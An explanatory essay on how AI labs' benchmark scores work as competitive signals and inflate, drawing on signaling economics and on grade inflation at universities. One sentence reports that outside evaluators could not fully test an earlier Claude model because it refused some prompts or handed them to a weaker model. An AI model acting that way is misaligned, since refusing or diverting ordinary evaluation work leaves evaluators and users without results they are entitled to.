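# Benchmark scores as competitive signals among AI labs, and how the scores inflate

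## What is a benchmark score, and who acts on it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. AI labs, the companies that build the leading models, publish benchmark scores with almost every release. Customers, investors and governments treat them as evidence of what the new model can do. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the announcement included a table of forty rows.

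Benchmarking is much older than these companies. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as a simple method in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split their data in two, let model builders do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Benchmarks of this kind appeared in the late 1950s with little theory behind them, and researchers ignored what theory there was. Machine learning researchers put test data on the internet even though statisticians advised keeping it locked away.

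It worked anyway, and Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are good for ranking models even though they are bad for measuring them. His main example is ImageNet, a photo-classification test that dominated the 2010s. Researchers later trained the important ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and the designs ranked in the same order. A model's accuracy, however, does not carry over even between similar datasets, so on this view a score of 80% means little outside the test that produced it.

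Hardt doubts that the rankings are still so dependable. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators no longer know what is in each model's training data. Because one model can now attempt almost any task, evaluators also merge many tests into a single ranking. Adding a weak model to that ranking can change the order at the top.

### How a score is made

FrontierCode 2.0 is a programming test from the software company Cognition. In each task, an AI model must change a real open-source project, and the change must be good enough to merge. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis also runs the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model attempts each of the 132 tasks three times. Automatic tests check the code, and a second AI model grades the change against a written rubric. A change that fails any "blocking" check scores zero.

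The score is then an average. Where each attempt simply passes or fails, the formula is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k,

where p is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and k is the number of attempts across all tasks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its chart of FrontierCode 2.0 scores showed Fable at 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable's lead over Astra amounts to about eight of the benchmark's 132 tasks.

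Cognition chose the tasks and defined success, while Anthropic decided how to run its own model, most importantly how much "effort" to allow, which is the amount of computing the model spends on reasoning before it answers. Fable scored 49.1% at the Xhigh setting. It scored lower at the Max setting, which cost more, at an average of $44.70 a task. The chart shows Google's Carbon at Medium effort, so some unknown part of Fable's eight-point lead over it may come from the difference in settings.

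Labs also choose the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement discloses that, on an earlier version of FrontierCode, the model received a standing message telling it to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for clean, mergeable code. OpenAI took the message from its own coding product and says it did not tune it for the test, but the message comes close to describing what the graders look for.

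A model's score can change a lot with the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific one (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while OpenAI's preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out.

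OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% and mentioned the harness in a footnote. Neither that score nor the lower one under common rules is false. The higher score is relevant to customers who will use OpenAI's own software, and the lower one is needed to compare labs. The foundation now plans to publish both side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

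A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports one physics result as "pass@8", which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would average 30% with one attempt per problem and about 94% with eight (1 − 0.7⁸). Google applied pass@8 to every model in the comparison, which keeps the ranking fair but makes the scores themselves hard to interpret.

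### Who produces the score

Many of the scores in a launch announcement come from the lab itself, which picks the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. In Anthropic's chart, one of its two new models led on 13 of 15 lines, and several lines had no figure for Carbon. OpenAI's forty rows give the maximum score "at any effort", and some come from internal tests that no outsider can repeat. The figures can also change after publication. The Next Web reported that Fortune's Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found five altered metrics, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

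Such tables also include losses. OpenAI's showed Astra losing to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by 57.2% to 65.0%. It also showed Astra behind on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking.

That index is a score from an outside evaluator. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions and averages nine tests, weighting knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. When AI models grade office work, it uses judges from three labs to limit bias toward models from a judge's own lab. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page gives that model 65 points, the highest of 74 models. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second on November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

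On the same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The claims are compatible because the tests differ, and each lab has good reason to talk about the ones it wins.

Outside evaluators depend on what a lab will let them use. Several could not fully test the earlier Claude Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

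A ranking built from users' votes needs no answer key. A website shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the visitor's own question, the visitor picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such votes into ratings. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, made the format popular. The ratings usually follow the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

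probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings for AA-3D, a test of building interactive 3D scenes, with human graders instead of website visitors. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1,318 and Fable 5.2 scores 1,271. On the usual Elo scale, that 47-point gap means graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. A model can therefore rank first because of a fairly slight preference, and the scene graders like more may not be the one that works better.

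### Who reads scores

Customers use scores to decide which model to try and which to pay for. Franzen suggested that the most useful number for business buyers in Anthropic's November release was the $6.72 average cost of a FrontierCode task with Fable 5.2 at High effort. Many buyers don't rely on published figures alone. OpenAI's Astra announcement quotes the trading firm Jane Street on the results of the firm's private coding tests, though OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

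Interviews suggest that this caution is common. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2025 study in which Hardy and colleagues interviewed people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. Everyone used the scores to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks adequate for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged them too weak to support a real decision. Koyejo calls the first use a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and the second a certificate, which has to justify trust in a particular level of performance.

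Investors decide whether to fund a lab or hold its shares. Hardt notes that chief executives now quote test results to shareholders, such as scores on MMLU, a college-level multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. He also mentions an underdog's reasoning scores that shook world stock markets, evidently those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek in January 2025. It is harder to document how much weight investors give the scores themselves, since a launch brings much other news. Fortune (2025) covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a release under competitive pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, and OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as beating all existing models by a wide margin. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red.

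Governments were among the first to use benchmark scores. Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). In 1987 the US military's research agency DARPA tested speech systems and found that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long shortage of funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Regulators today instead have to decide whether a system is safe enough to allow, and Koyejo thinks theirs is the hardest position of all. A company that distrusts a score can run a pilot, but a regulator often has to rely on evidence from before the system is in use, and the firms it regulates will aim at whatever threshold it sets.

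The labs' own staff use scores to guide training and to decide how to release a model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic therefore kept its existing biological safeguards. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, and launched a version that refuses to write working exploits. A high score on these tests leads to restrictions and extra work, so a lab may have a commercial interest in a low one.

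### Capability, preparation and cheating

All these readers want to know a model's latent capability, which is how good it is at the work a test is meant to represent. Outsiders cannot observe this directly. An engineering manager wants to know whether Fable 5.2 will write acceptable changes to her own company's code, but she has to guess from a sample, its results on 132 FrontierCode tasks.

There is some evidence that a single quality underlies scores on different benchmarks. In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task-specific training before each test, and one factor then accounted for nearly all the variation in scores across tests. They describe that factor as a model's potential after adaptation, which can differ from its performance at release.

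Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the real fix for a FrontierCode task is already online, a model may have been trained on it and can reproduce it without solving the task. OpenAI raised this worry about its own perfect score on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may explain part of the drop, and harder flaws or a stricter measure of success may explain the rest, but these causes cannot be separated using the published figures. Astra stayed ahead of Sol on both versions.

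Training on the test task means preparing a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the actual test questions. A lab might collect ten thousand coding problems from other projects, in the style of FrontierCode, and train on them. Hardt compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not.

Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the capability they are meant to measure. Suppose a lab's old model scores 40% on a public test and its new model scores 60%. On fresh questions of equal difficulty, the old model still scores 40%, but the new one scores 48%. The gain on fresh questions is only 8 points, so 12 of the 20 points gained on the public test are inflation.

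A lab that knowingly trains on the answers, or reports a score it never obtained, is cheating. Contamination often happens without that intent, because web crawls collect test questions. Training on the test task breaks no rule, and Koyejo says it "is not cheating" even though it distorts rankings. Some of it is good engineering, because a model that has practiced on ten thousand code repairs is probably better at repairing code. But when one lab has practiced for a test much more than another, the gap between their scores reflects preparation as well as skill. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination but not uneven practice, because a lab needs to know only the style of the questions to practice. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before scoring it.

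A buyer who reads "49.1%" cannot see how much practice lies behind it, but the lab knows this, as well as how its model did at every setting it tried and which results it left out of the chart. The lab also gains customers, funding and reputation when its audience believes the model is better, whether or not it is. Economists call a result like this a signal, because others use it to infer a quality they cannot see. A signal deserves more trust the harder it would be for a weaker lab to produce the same number.

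## When does a costly signal reveal who is capable?

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained why difficulty matters by asking what an employer can learn from an applicant's education. His answer holds even if the education is useless on the job.

In Spence's model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, so it has to judge them by their visible characteristics. Spence calls the characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, indices. Signals are characteristics that applicants can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education. The employer starts with beliefs about what each level of education indicates about productivity, and offers wages to match. Applicants weigh those wages against the money, time and effort the education would take. When the employer later sees how productive the new workers are, it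 corrects any belief that turned out wrong. The market is in equilibrium when the employer's beliefs lead applicants to behave in a way that confirms them.

His example has two kinds of worker, one who produces 1 for the employer and one who produces 2. A level of education y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to choose any level except 0 or y*. The less productive worker chooses 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive worker chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell from workers' education how productive each one is, even though the education has not made anyone more productive.

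A costly signal reveals who is capable only if raising the signal increases the weaker sender's cost faster than the capable sender's, which economists call the single-crossing condition. If capable and less capable workers faced the same costs of education, they would respond to wages in the same way, and employers could not use education to tell them apart. Spence adds that a characteristic can work as a signal for one type of job but not for another. Similarly, a coding benchmark may separate labs by how well their models write code but not by how well those models answer customer complaints.

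### Two labs and a bar

Suppose that being thought capable is worth $60 million to an AI lab. Each extra point on a benchmark costs a capable lab $2 million and a weaker lab $5 million. All labs start at the same score, and readers treat a lab as capable if it has raised its score by at least a certain number of points, called the bar.

The weaker lab stays away if reaching the bar would cost it at least 60, which means a bar of 12 points or more (60 / 5). The capable lab is willing to reach the bar if that costs it no more than 60, which means 30 points or fewer (60 / 2). Any bar from 12 to 30 therefore separates the labs. (At exactly 12 the weaker lab breaks even, and the example assumes that it then stays out.)

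The lowest of these bars is 12, where the capable lab spends 24 and keeps 36. At a bar of 30, it spends everything it gains. Readers learn the same thing either way, and Spence says of his own example that a higher requirement improves the sorting "not one bit." Nothing in the model moves the market toward the lowest bar, because the bar is wherever readers believe it is, and a lab that falls below it looks weak.

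The capable lab may be better off without the test. If half of all labs are capable and readers have no scores, they will value every lab at the average, which is 30. The capable lab does better than that with a bar of 12, but worse with any bar above 15. Even then it has to take part, because readers would otherwise treat it as weak. Competition for rank can push the spending higher.

If the stakes rise to 150, the weaker lab will pay for up to 30 points, so the lowest bar that separates the labs goes from 12 to 30. The capable lab's score increases by 18 points and its spending goes from 24 to 60. Its capability has not changed, so the whole increase in its score is inflation. Readers still learn only which lab is the capable one.

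Higher stakes do more damage if the test has a ceiling. Suppose no lab can gain more than 20 points. With stakes of 60, the ceiling doesn't matter, because a bar of 12 points is below it. With stakes of 150, a weaker lab can reach the maximum at a cost of 100, so no bar on the test will keep it out. If half the labs are capable, and a lab's reward is proportional to the probability that readers give to its being capable, then half of the weaker labs will reach the maximum. A lab with a perfect score then has a two-in-three chance of being capable, and the weaker labs that reach it get a reward of 100, equal to their cost. Once the stakes reach 200, all the weaker labs reach the maximum, and a lab with a perfect score is only as likely to be capable as any other lab, one in two. Saturation, where the leading models all score near the maximum, can come about in this way as well as through real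 progress.

Spence found a similar problem when the signal comes only in large steps. In the lab example with stakes of 60, a test might award either 10 points or 35. The weaker lab would spend 50 to score 10, and the capable lab would not spend 70 to score 35, so neither score separates the two labs.

Separation also fails if preparation costs both labs the same. At 3 per point, both labs will pay for any bar below 20 and neither will pay for one above it. Something close to this happens when the answers to a test leak, since training on an answer key costs about the same however good the lab's models are. The cost advantage might also reverse partway up the scale. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022) analyze signaling under a "double-crossing" condition instead of the usual single-crossing one. On a benchmark, general capability might lower the cost of the early points, while the last few depend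 on learning the test's quirks, which a weaker lab with a large preparation team could do better.

In another equilibrium, every lab sends the signal and readers learn nothing from it. Suppose readers treat any lab that has gained fewer than 5 points as weak and all others as average. With stakes of 60, looking average is worth 30, so even the weaker lab will spend the 25 needed to gain 5 points, and both labs do. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information. Parts of a launch table may work this way, since leaving them out would look suspicious but including them does not set a lab apart.

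### When labs also differ in how well they prepare

In the example so far, the lab with the better model can also raise its score more easily. But real labs may differ in how well they prepare for tests, for reasons that have little to do with capability. One may have more practice data, a bigger evaluation team or fewer scruples.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies senders who differ in two ways. Each has a "natural action", which is what it would do if nobody were judging, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily it can go beyond that. For a lab, the natural action is the score its model would get without special preparation, which here stands for latent capability. A high score may come from high capability, skillful gaming or both. The paper shows that as the stakes rise, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

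A simple version, close to the leading example in Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on a follow-up paper, shows how this happens. A lab has capability q and adds an amount g by gaming:

score = q + g

payoff = k·E[q | score] − g²/(2γ)

Here k is the stakes, E[q | score] is readers' best estimate of the lab's capability given its score, and γ is the lab's gaming ability. A higher γ makes gaming cheaper. Let β be the weight that readers put on the score, so that their estimate rises by β for each extra point. One more unit of gaming then earns the lab kβ and costs it g/γ. The lab stops where the two are equal:

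g = γkβ

Readers choose β knowing that labs behave this way. Suppose that q and γ are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and that there is no other noise. The variance of scores is then 1 + k²β², and only the 1 comes from capability. The best weight for readers is capability's share of the total:

β = 1 / (1 + k²β²), or β(1 + k²β²) = 1

So β is also the score's informativeness, the share of variation in scores that reflects variation in capability. The table gives the solution for three levels of stakes, with an average γ of 5, which keeps gaming ability positive for nearly every lab. Inflation is measured in standard deviations of capability.

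| Stakes (k) | Informativeness (β) | Average inflation | Spread of inflation (standard deviation) | Chance that the higher scorer of two labs is more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 65% |

Even at stakes of 10, picking the lab with the higher score is more reliable than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. This is partly because readers have become skeptical of scores. If they took scores at face value (β = 1), labs would game them so much that informativeness would fall to about 1%.

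Readers could learn even more from scores if they could commit in advance to how much weight to give them. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out the case with stakes of 1. A reader who commits to a weight of 0.59, instead of 0.68, gives labs less reason to game, and informativeness rises to 0.74. But once the scores are in, the reader will want to raise the weight to 0.74 to match their higher informativeness. A search engine that sets its own ranking rules might keep its commitment, but banks that compete for borrowers cannot, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses out to its rivals. Customers and investors choosing among AI labs are more like the banks.

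In the same paper, the loss of information depends on how much senders vary in gaming skill relative to quality. If labs' capabilities move closer together while their gaming skills stay equally varied, scores become less informative. At stakes of 1, halving the spread of capability cuts informativeness from 0.68 to 0.50.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing a signal to additional observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. Each new audience for benchmark scores gives labs another reason to raise them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, and concludes that the incentives around benchmarks have grown substantially. A researcher who only wants to follow the field's progress then gets a less informative signal because other people base their spending on the scores.

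### Equal and unequal inflation

Scores become less informative because some labs inflate more than others and readers don't know which. Average inflation in the table nearly triples, from 3.4 to 10.0, but readers who understand the situation subtract it. If every lab had the same gaming ability, scores would reveal capability exactly, however high the stakes.

Two labs have models that would score 50 and 45 without special preparation. If preparation adds 10 points to each score, the published scores are 60 and 55. A reader who knows about the 10 points can recover both true scores, and one who doesn't will still rank the labs correctly. If preparation adds 4 points to the better lab's score and 12 to the other's, the published scores are 54 and 57, and the order is wrong. A reader who knew both amounts could correct the scores, but usually only the labs know them.

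If all models' scores are inflated by the same unknown amount, readers can still tell which model is better. The inflation does harm readers who need to know how well a model performs, such as a regulator with a safety threshold. If the unknown amount differs between models, it also harms readers who only want to know which model is better.

Luck has the same effect as unequal gaming, and the equations above leave it out. A model may happen to do well on the particular tasks in a benchmark, and the model at the top of a ranking is more likely than most to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on several leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the probable inflation from luck in the current leaders' scores. Halving that inflation takes about four times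 as many tasks.

However, there is good evidence that higher stakes can make a test more informative. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied the ENEM, a Brazilian exam that the government created to measure the quality of high schools. From 2009 on, the country's selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, some immediately and others five or more years later. Because most Brazilians go to college near home, the same exam had high stakes for students in some states and low stakes in others for several years. Reyes and colleagues compared students who would probably have taken the exam whether its stakes were high or low.

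When the stakes rose, the gap in scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%. Private schools whose curriculum was built around test preparation gained the most. But the correlation between students' scores and how they later did in college, measured by whether they stayed and graduated, also rose by roughly 10–30%. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on the skills that best predicted success in college. (The data came too early in the students' careers to settle whether scores also predicted earnings better.)

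This does not contradict Frankel and Kartik, whose result is about the natural action alone. The ability to prepare well for an exam may reflect diligence or a talent for learning new material, and a college wants both. If gaming ability tends to go with the quality that readers care about, scores hold up much better. In the linear example, a correlation of 0.5 between q and γ raises informativeness from 0.68 to 0.85 at stakes of 1, and from 0.20 to 0.53 at stakes of 10. (With a correlation, informativeness is no longer equal to β.)

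Capability and preparation seem likely to be somewhat correlated among AI labs, since money and good engineers help with both. The correlation could also be negative, as in Frankel and Kartik's example of online sellers who buy fake reviews and may also cut corners on the product. The breadth of the preparation probably matters too. The Brazilian students were studying for an essay and 180 questions across four subjects, which cover much of what a high school is supposed to teach. A lab that practices on one narrow question format may gain little that its customers can use.

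### What silence tells a reader

A lab can also withhold a score. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that withholding information should rarely help, because people will take silence as bad news.

Suppose readers know that every lab has taken a test and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A lab can hide its score but cannot fake it. If every lab kept quiet, readers would guess 50 for each, so labs above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then guess 25 for the labs still silent, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every lab with a score above zero has published, so readers learn all the scores even though no law requires disclosure.

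The argument may help explain why OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included its loss on Humanity's Last Exam, a test so well known that readers would have noticed its omission.

It fails when readers do not know which tests a lab has run. A silent lab may have a bad result or no result, so labs with bad results can hide among those with none. If readers think there is a 50% chance that a lab took the test in the example, then every lab with a score below about 41 stays silent, and readers' best guess for any silent lab is also 41. Even if they are 90% sure, labs scoring below 24 can hide. Shishkin (2020) studies a sender who can choose what kind of evidence to look for when the audience is unsure whether any exists. If finding evidence is unlikely enough, the sender does best with a certificate that shows only whether quality is above a threshold.

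AI labs can easily inflate their scores, since readers see only the runs that a lab chose to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few favored companies could test many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best result. Other companies had fewer chances to get a high score by luck. The practice therefore inflated scores unequally, and readers who did not know about it could not tell by how much, even though each published score came from real votes.

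Competition can make senders of information more open or less open. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers several senders with evidence about the same question and finds that when hiding or falsifying information costs money, each sender reveals more if the others do. When disclosure costs money instead, each sender reveals less if the others reveal more, and the audience can end up worse off with more senders. Running a long list of expensive benchmarks in a form that outsiders can check is closer to the case where disclosure costs money.

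A reader with enough power can demand every result, but some American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit their test scores. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik are puzzled by the usual justification for this, because a college could see all the scores and give them as little weight as it liked.

### How well the models fit a benchmark

An AI lab resembles Spence's job applicant in many ways, and the cost condition plausibly holds for many tests. A lab with an excellent coding model gets a high score on FrontierCode largely from its ordinary training, while a weaker lab would have to spend heavily on practice to come close.

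Spence's model fits AI labs less well on reputation. He assumed that there are many applicants and that each is on the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead. There are only a few leading AI labs, and each releases several models a year. If readers catch a lab inflating its scores, they may discount its next launch. This gives labs a reason to hold back even when gaming is easy, and the reason is stronger when they are more likely to be caught.

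A lab also can't always choose its score. Spence notes that when changing a characteristic costs more than anyone could gain from it, people don't change it, and a potential signal becomes in effect an index, a fixed characteristic. Owning a house works this way for loan applicants, since nobody buys one just to impress a lender. A benchmark score would work the same way if the benchmark were so hard to prepare for that labs wouldn't do it just to raise their scores.

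Benchmarks differ from the signals studied by Spence and by Frankel and Kartik mainly in that effort spent on a benchmark may improve the model. Frankel and Kartik treat gaming as pure waste, as Spence does with education in his main example. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) instead assumes that developers' investments change what their models can do, and that a leaderboard compares the resulting capabilities. In that setting, a ranking influences what labs build as well as how capable they look.

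Spence allowed for useful education, and warned that if it is too productive for its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. In the two-lab example, suppose each point of preparation also improves the product by an amount worth 1 to the lab. The net costs per point fall from 2 and 5 to 1 and 4, so with stakes of 60, any bar from 15 to 60 separates the labs. If the improvement is instead worth 6 per point, more than it costs either lab, both will train to the test's maximum for the sake of the product alone. Their scores will then be identical, though their models may still differ on work outside the test.

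Readers of a signal have a reason to reward the effort behind it when they benefit from that effort. Frankel and Kartik note in their slides that if manipulation is productive, the best weight to put on the data goes up, even though the data then reveal less about each sender's natural quality. If buyers take a coding benchmark seriously, every lab's model may get better at coding while the scores become a worse guide to which lab is ahead.

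## What happened when grades and degrees inflated?

A's made up 24% of undergraduate grades at Harvard in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (2025), a report by Amanda Claybaugh, the college's dean of undergraduate education. Universities, like AI labs, issue scores that outsiders rely on, know more than those outsiders about what the scores reflect, and benefit when the scores look good. Economists have tried to explain why universities inflate grades even though inflation makes an A worth less, and their explanations can be compared with decades of records.

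### Why a school can't keep its grades honest

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) starts from the problem that transcripts are hard for employers to interpret. Employers see how many A's a school gave but not how able its students are, so when a school gives many A's, they can't be sure whether it had an unusually good class or graded leniently.

Suppose a school has 100 graduates a year. The class is strong one year in four, with 60 good students, and has 30 good students in other years. A good student is worth $100,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $50,000, and employers pay each graduate what they expect that graduate to be worth. The school can give either 60 A's or 30. It wants all its graduates to earn well, but it cares three times as much about a dollar earned by a good student as about one earned by a mediocre student, perhaps because successful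 alumni bring donations and prestige.

If employers assumed that every A went to a good student, the school could give 60 A's in an ordinary year, and 30 mediocre students would gain $50,000 each without the good students losing anything. So honest grading is not an equilibrium. Constant inflation isn't one either, because if the school gave 60 A's every year, an A would be worth $81,250. Each good student would then lose $18,750 in an ordinary year, and the school cares more about that loss than about the $31,250 that each mediocre student would gain.

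The school therefore inflates some of the time. The probability that it does so in an ordinary year is

p = [π / (1 − π)] × (φ_F / φ_U) × 1 / (R − 1),

where π is the chance of a strong class, φ_F and φ_U are the shares of good students in strong and ordinary classes, and R is the extra weight on good students. (If the formula gives more than 1, the school always inflates.) Here p is 1/3 × 2 × 1/2, or one in three. When employers see 60 A's, the class is truly strong half the time, and they pay an A student $87,500.

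This costs good students in strong years $12,500 each. The school loses too, because it does no better in ordinary years than it would with honest grading, and its best graduates earn less in strong years. It would like to commit to honest grading, but that means giving more A's in some years than in others, and outsiders can't check whether a given year's students deserve them.

Elite schools may inflate more in this model because strong classes are more common there, which makes a long list of A's easier to believe. A larger pay gap between good and mediocre students has no effect on p, since it raises the loss to good students in the same proportion as the gain to mediocre ones. In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, gaming takes effort and higher stakes always lead to more gaming. The chance of getting caught does reduce inflation. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is why physics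 departments grade more strictly than sociology departments, as a physics student's incompetence is easier to demonstrate.

Inflation spreads from one school to another when employers use each school's grades to judge the other's, because many A's at one school look less suspicious when the other school has given many too. Suppose that two schools each have a strong class in half of all years and an ordinary class in the rest, and that in 80% of years their classes are both strong or both ordinary. Suppose also that a school benefits from inflating only if employers will then put the chance that its class is strong at 75% or more on average. If the second school never inflates, the first inflates in about 11% of its ordinary years. That rises to 20% if the second school inflates in half of its ordinary years, and to 33% if it inflates in all of them.

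A school would also inflate in 33% of its ordinary years if employers could not compare it with any other. Comparison therefore restrains inflation, unless the other school always inflates. Inflation does not spread between schools if the quality of one school's class is unrelated to the quality of the other's.

Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, object that employers would struggle to know how closely student quality is correlated across schools. In their own account, schools inflate grades because they can free-ride. Employers pay everyone in the same job the same wage, regardless of university, so the wage for good jobs depends on the average quality of all the graduates who get them. A university that passes off a few weak students as strong gets them better jobs, while graduates of every university share the resulting fall in wages. As wages for good jobs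 fall, employers can afford to accept weaker A students, which leaves room for more inflation.

Employers in this model know exactly how much each university inflates, but universities inflate anyway. A few universities that refuse to inflate restrain the others. A wider gap between good and bad jobs makes inflation worse, unlike in Chan and colleagues' model.

### When the freedom to inflate might help

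Both models take student quality as given. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's 2014 paper, *Grading Standards and Education Quality*, schools choose how much to spend on teaching as well as how to grade. They still inflate grades, but when transcripts become less informative, employers rely more on a school's reputation, so schools gain more by improving the average quality of their graduates. Students may also work harder if better teaching makes their effort more worthwhile.

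A ban on grade inflation would make it easier for employers to pick out the best graduates, but from a weaker pool. Boleslavsky and Cotton show that employers can be better off without the ban, and may even be more likely to hire a high-ability graduate. For this to happen, schools must respond to the absence of a ban by investing more, and the gain from that investment must exceed the loss of information. If spending on teaching is fixed, inflation only does harm. Employers also have to notice which schools have improved, since otherwise schools can't build a reputation by investing.

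The model shows that this can happen, but it is hard to tell how often it does. Admissions deans at law and medical schools told Harvard that grade inflation had pushed them to rely more than they would like on the LSAT and MCAT, the national entrance exams. Those exams also measure the individual student, so a college has less reason to invest in its reputation than it has in the model.

### Did higher grades become worse signals?

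American college grades have risen for decades. Yang and Yip cite studies finding that the average rose by 0.43 points on the four-point scale between 1960 and 1974, and that the share of A's rose from 7% in 1969 to 26% in 1993. According to Boleslavsky and Cotton, the average has risen by 0.1 to 0.15 points a decade since the early 1980s. Grades have also become less spread out. Yang and Yip cite figures showing that between 1962–63 and 1985–86, the standard deviation of grades fell by 0.10 points to 0.69 at Williams College, and by 0.14 points to 0.77 across a group of other prominent colleges.

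A rise in grades is inflation only if students haven't improved to match. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues checked this for Los Angeles high schools in *Easy A's, Less Pay* (2026). Average grades there rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between 2004 and 2013. Among students with average scores on state tests, grades rose by 0.23 points, so students of similar measured ability were getting higher grades.

But inflated grades can still be good signals. *Is the Sky Falling?* (Pattison, Grodsky and Muller, 2013) argued that researchers should judge inflation by what grades still reveal about students instead of by their average. Using four nationally representative samples that begin with the high school class of 1972, the paper found that grades had lost little or none of their signaling power. It also found that grades had risen in high schools but fallen at four-year colleges, which conflicts with the other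 college figures. The paper came out before grades at Harvard began to climb faster in the late 2010s, so it can't show what happens when most grades are A's.

Harvard's records suggest that inflated grades can still separate strong students from weak ones but fail to separate the strongest from each other. In *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading compared the 2025 graduates' ranking by grade point average with a ranking based on how each student placed within each course. The two rankings had a correlation of about 94%. At the top, however, a group of students shared the same perfect average, and the college was calculating averages to five decimal places to decide who qualified for highest honors. The subcommittee thought differences that small were mostly noise.

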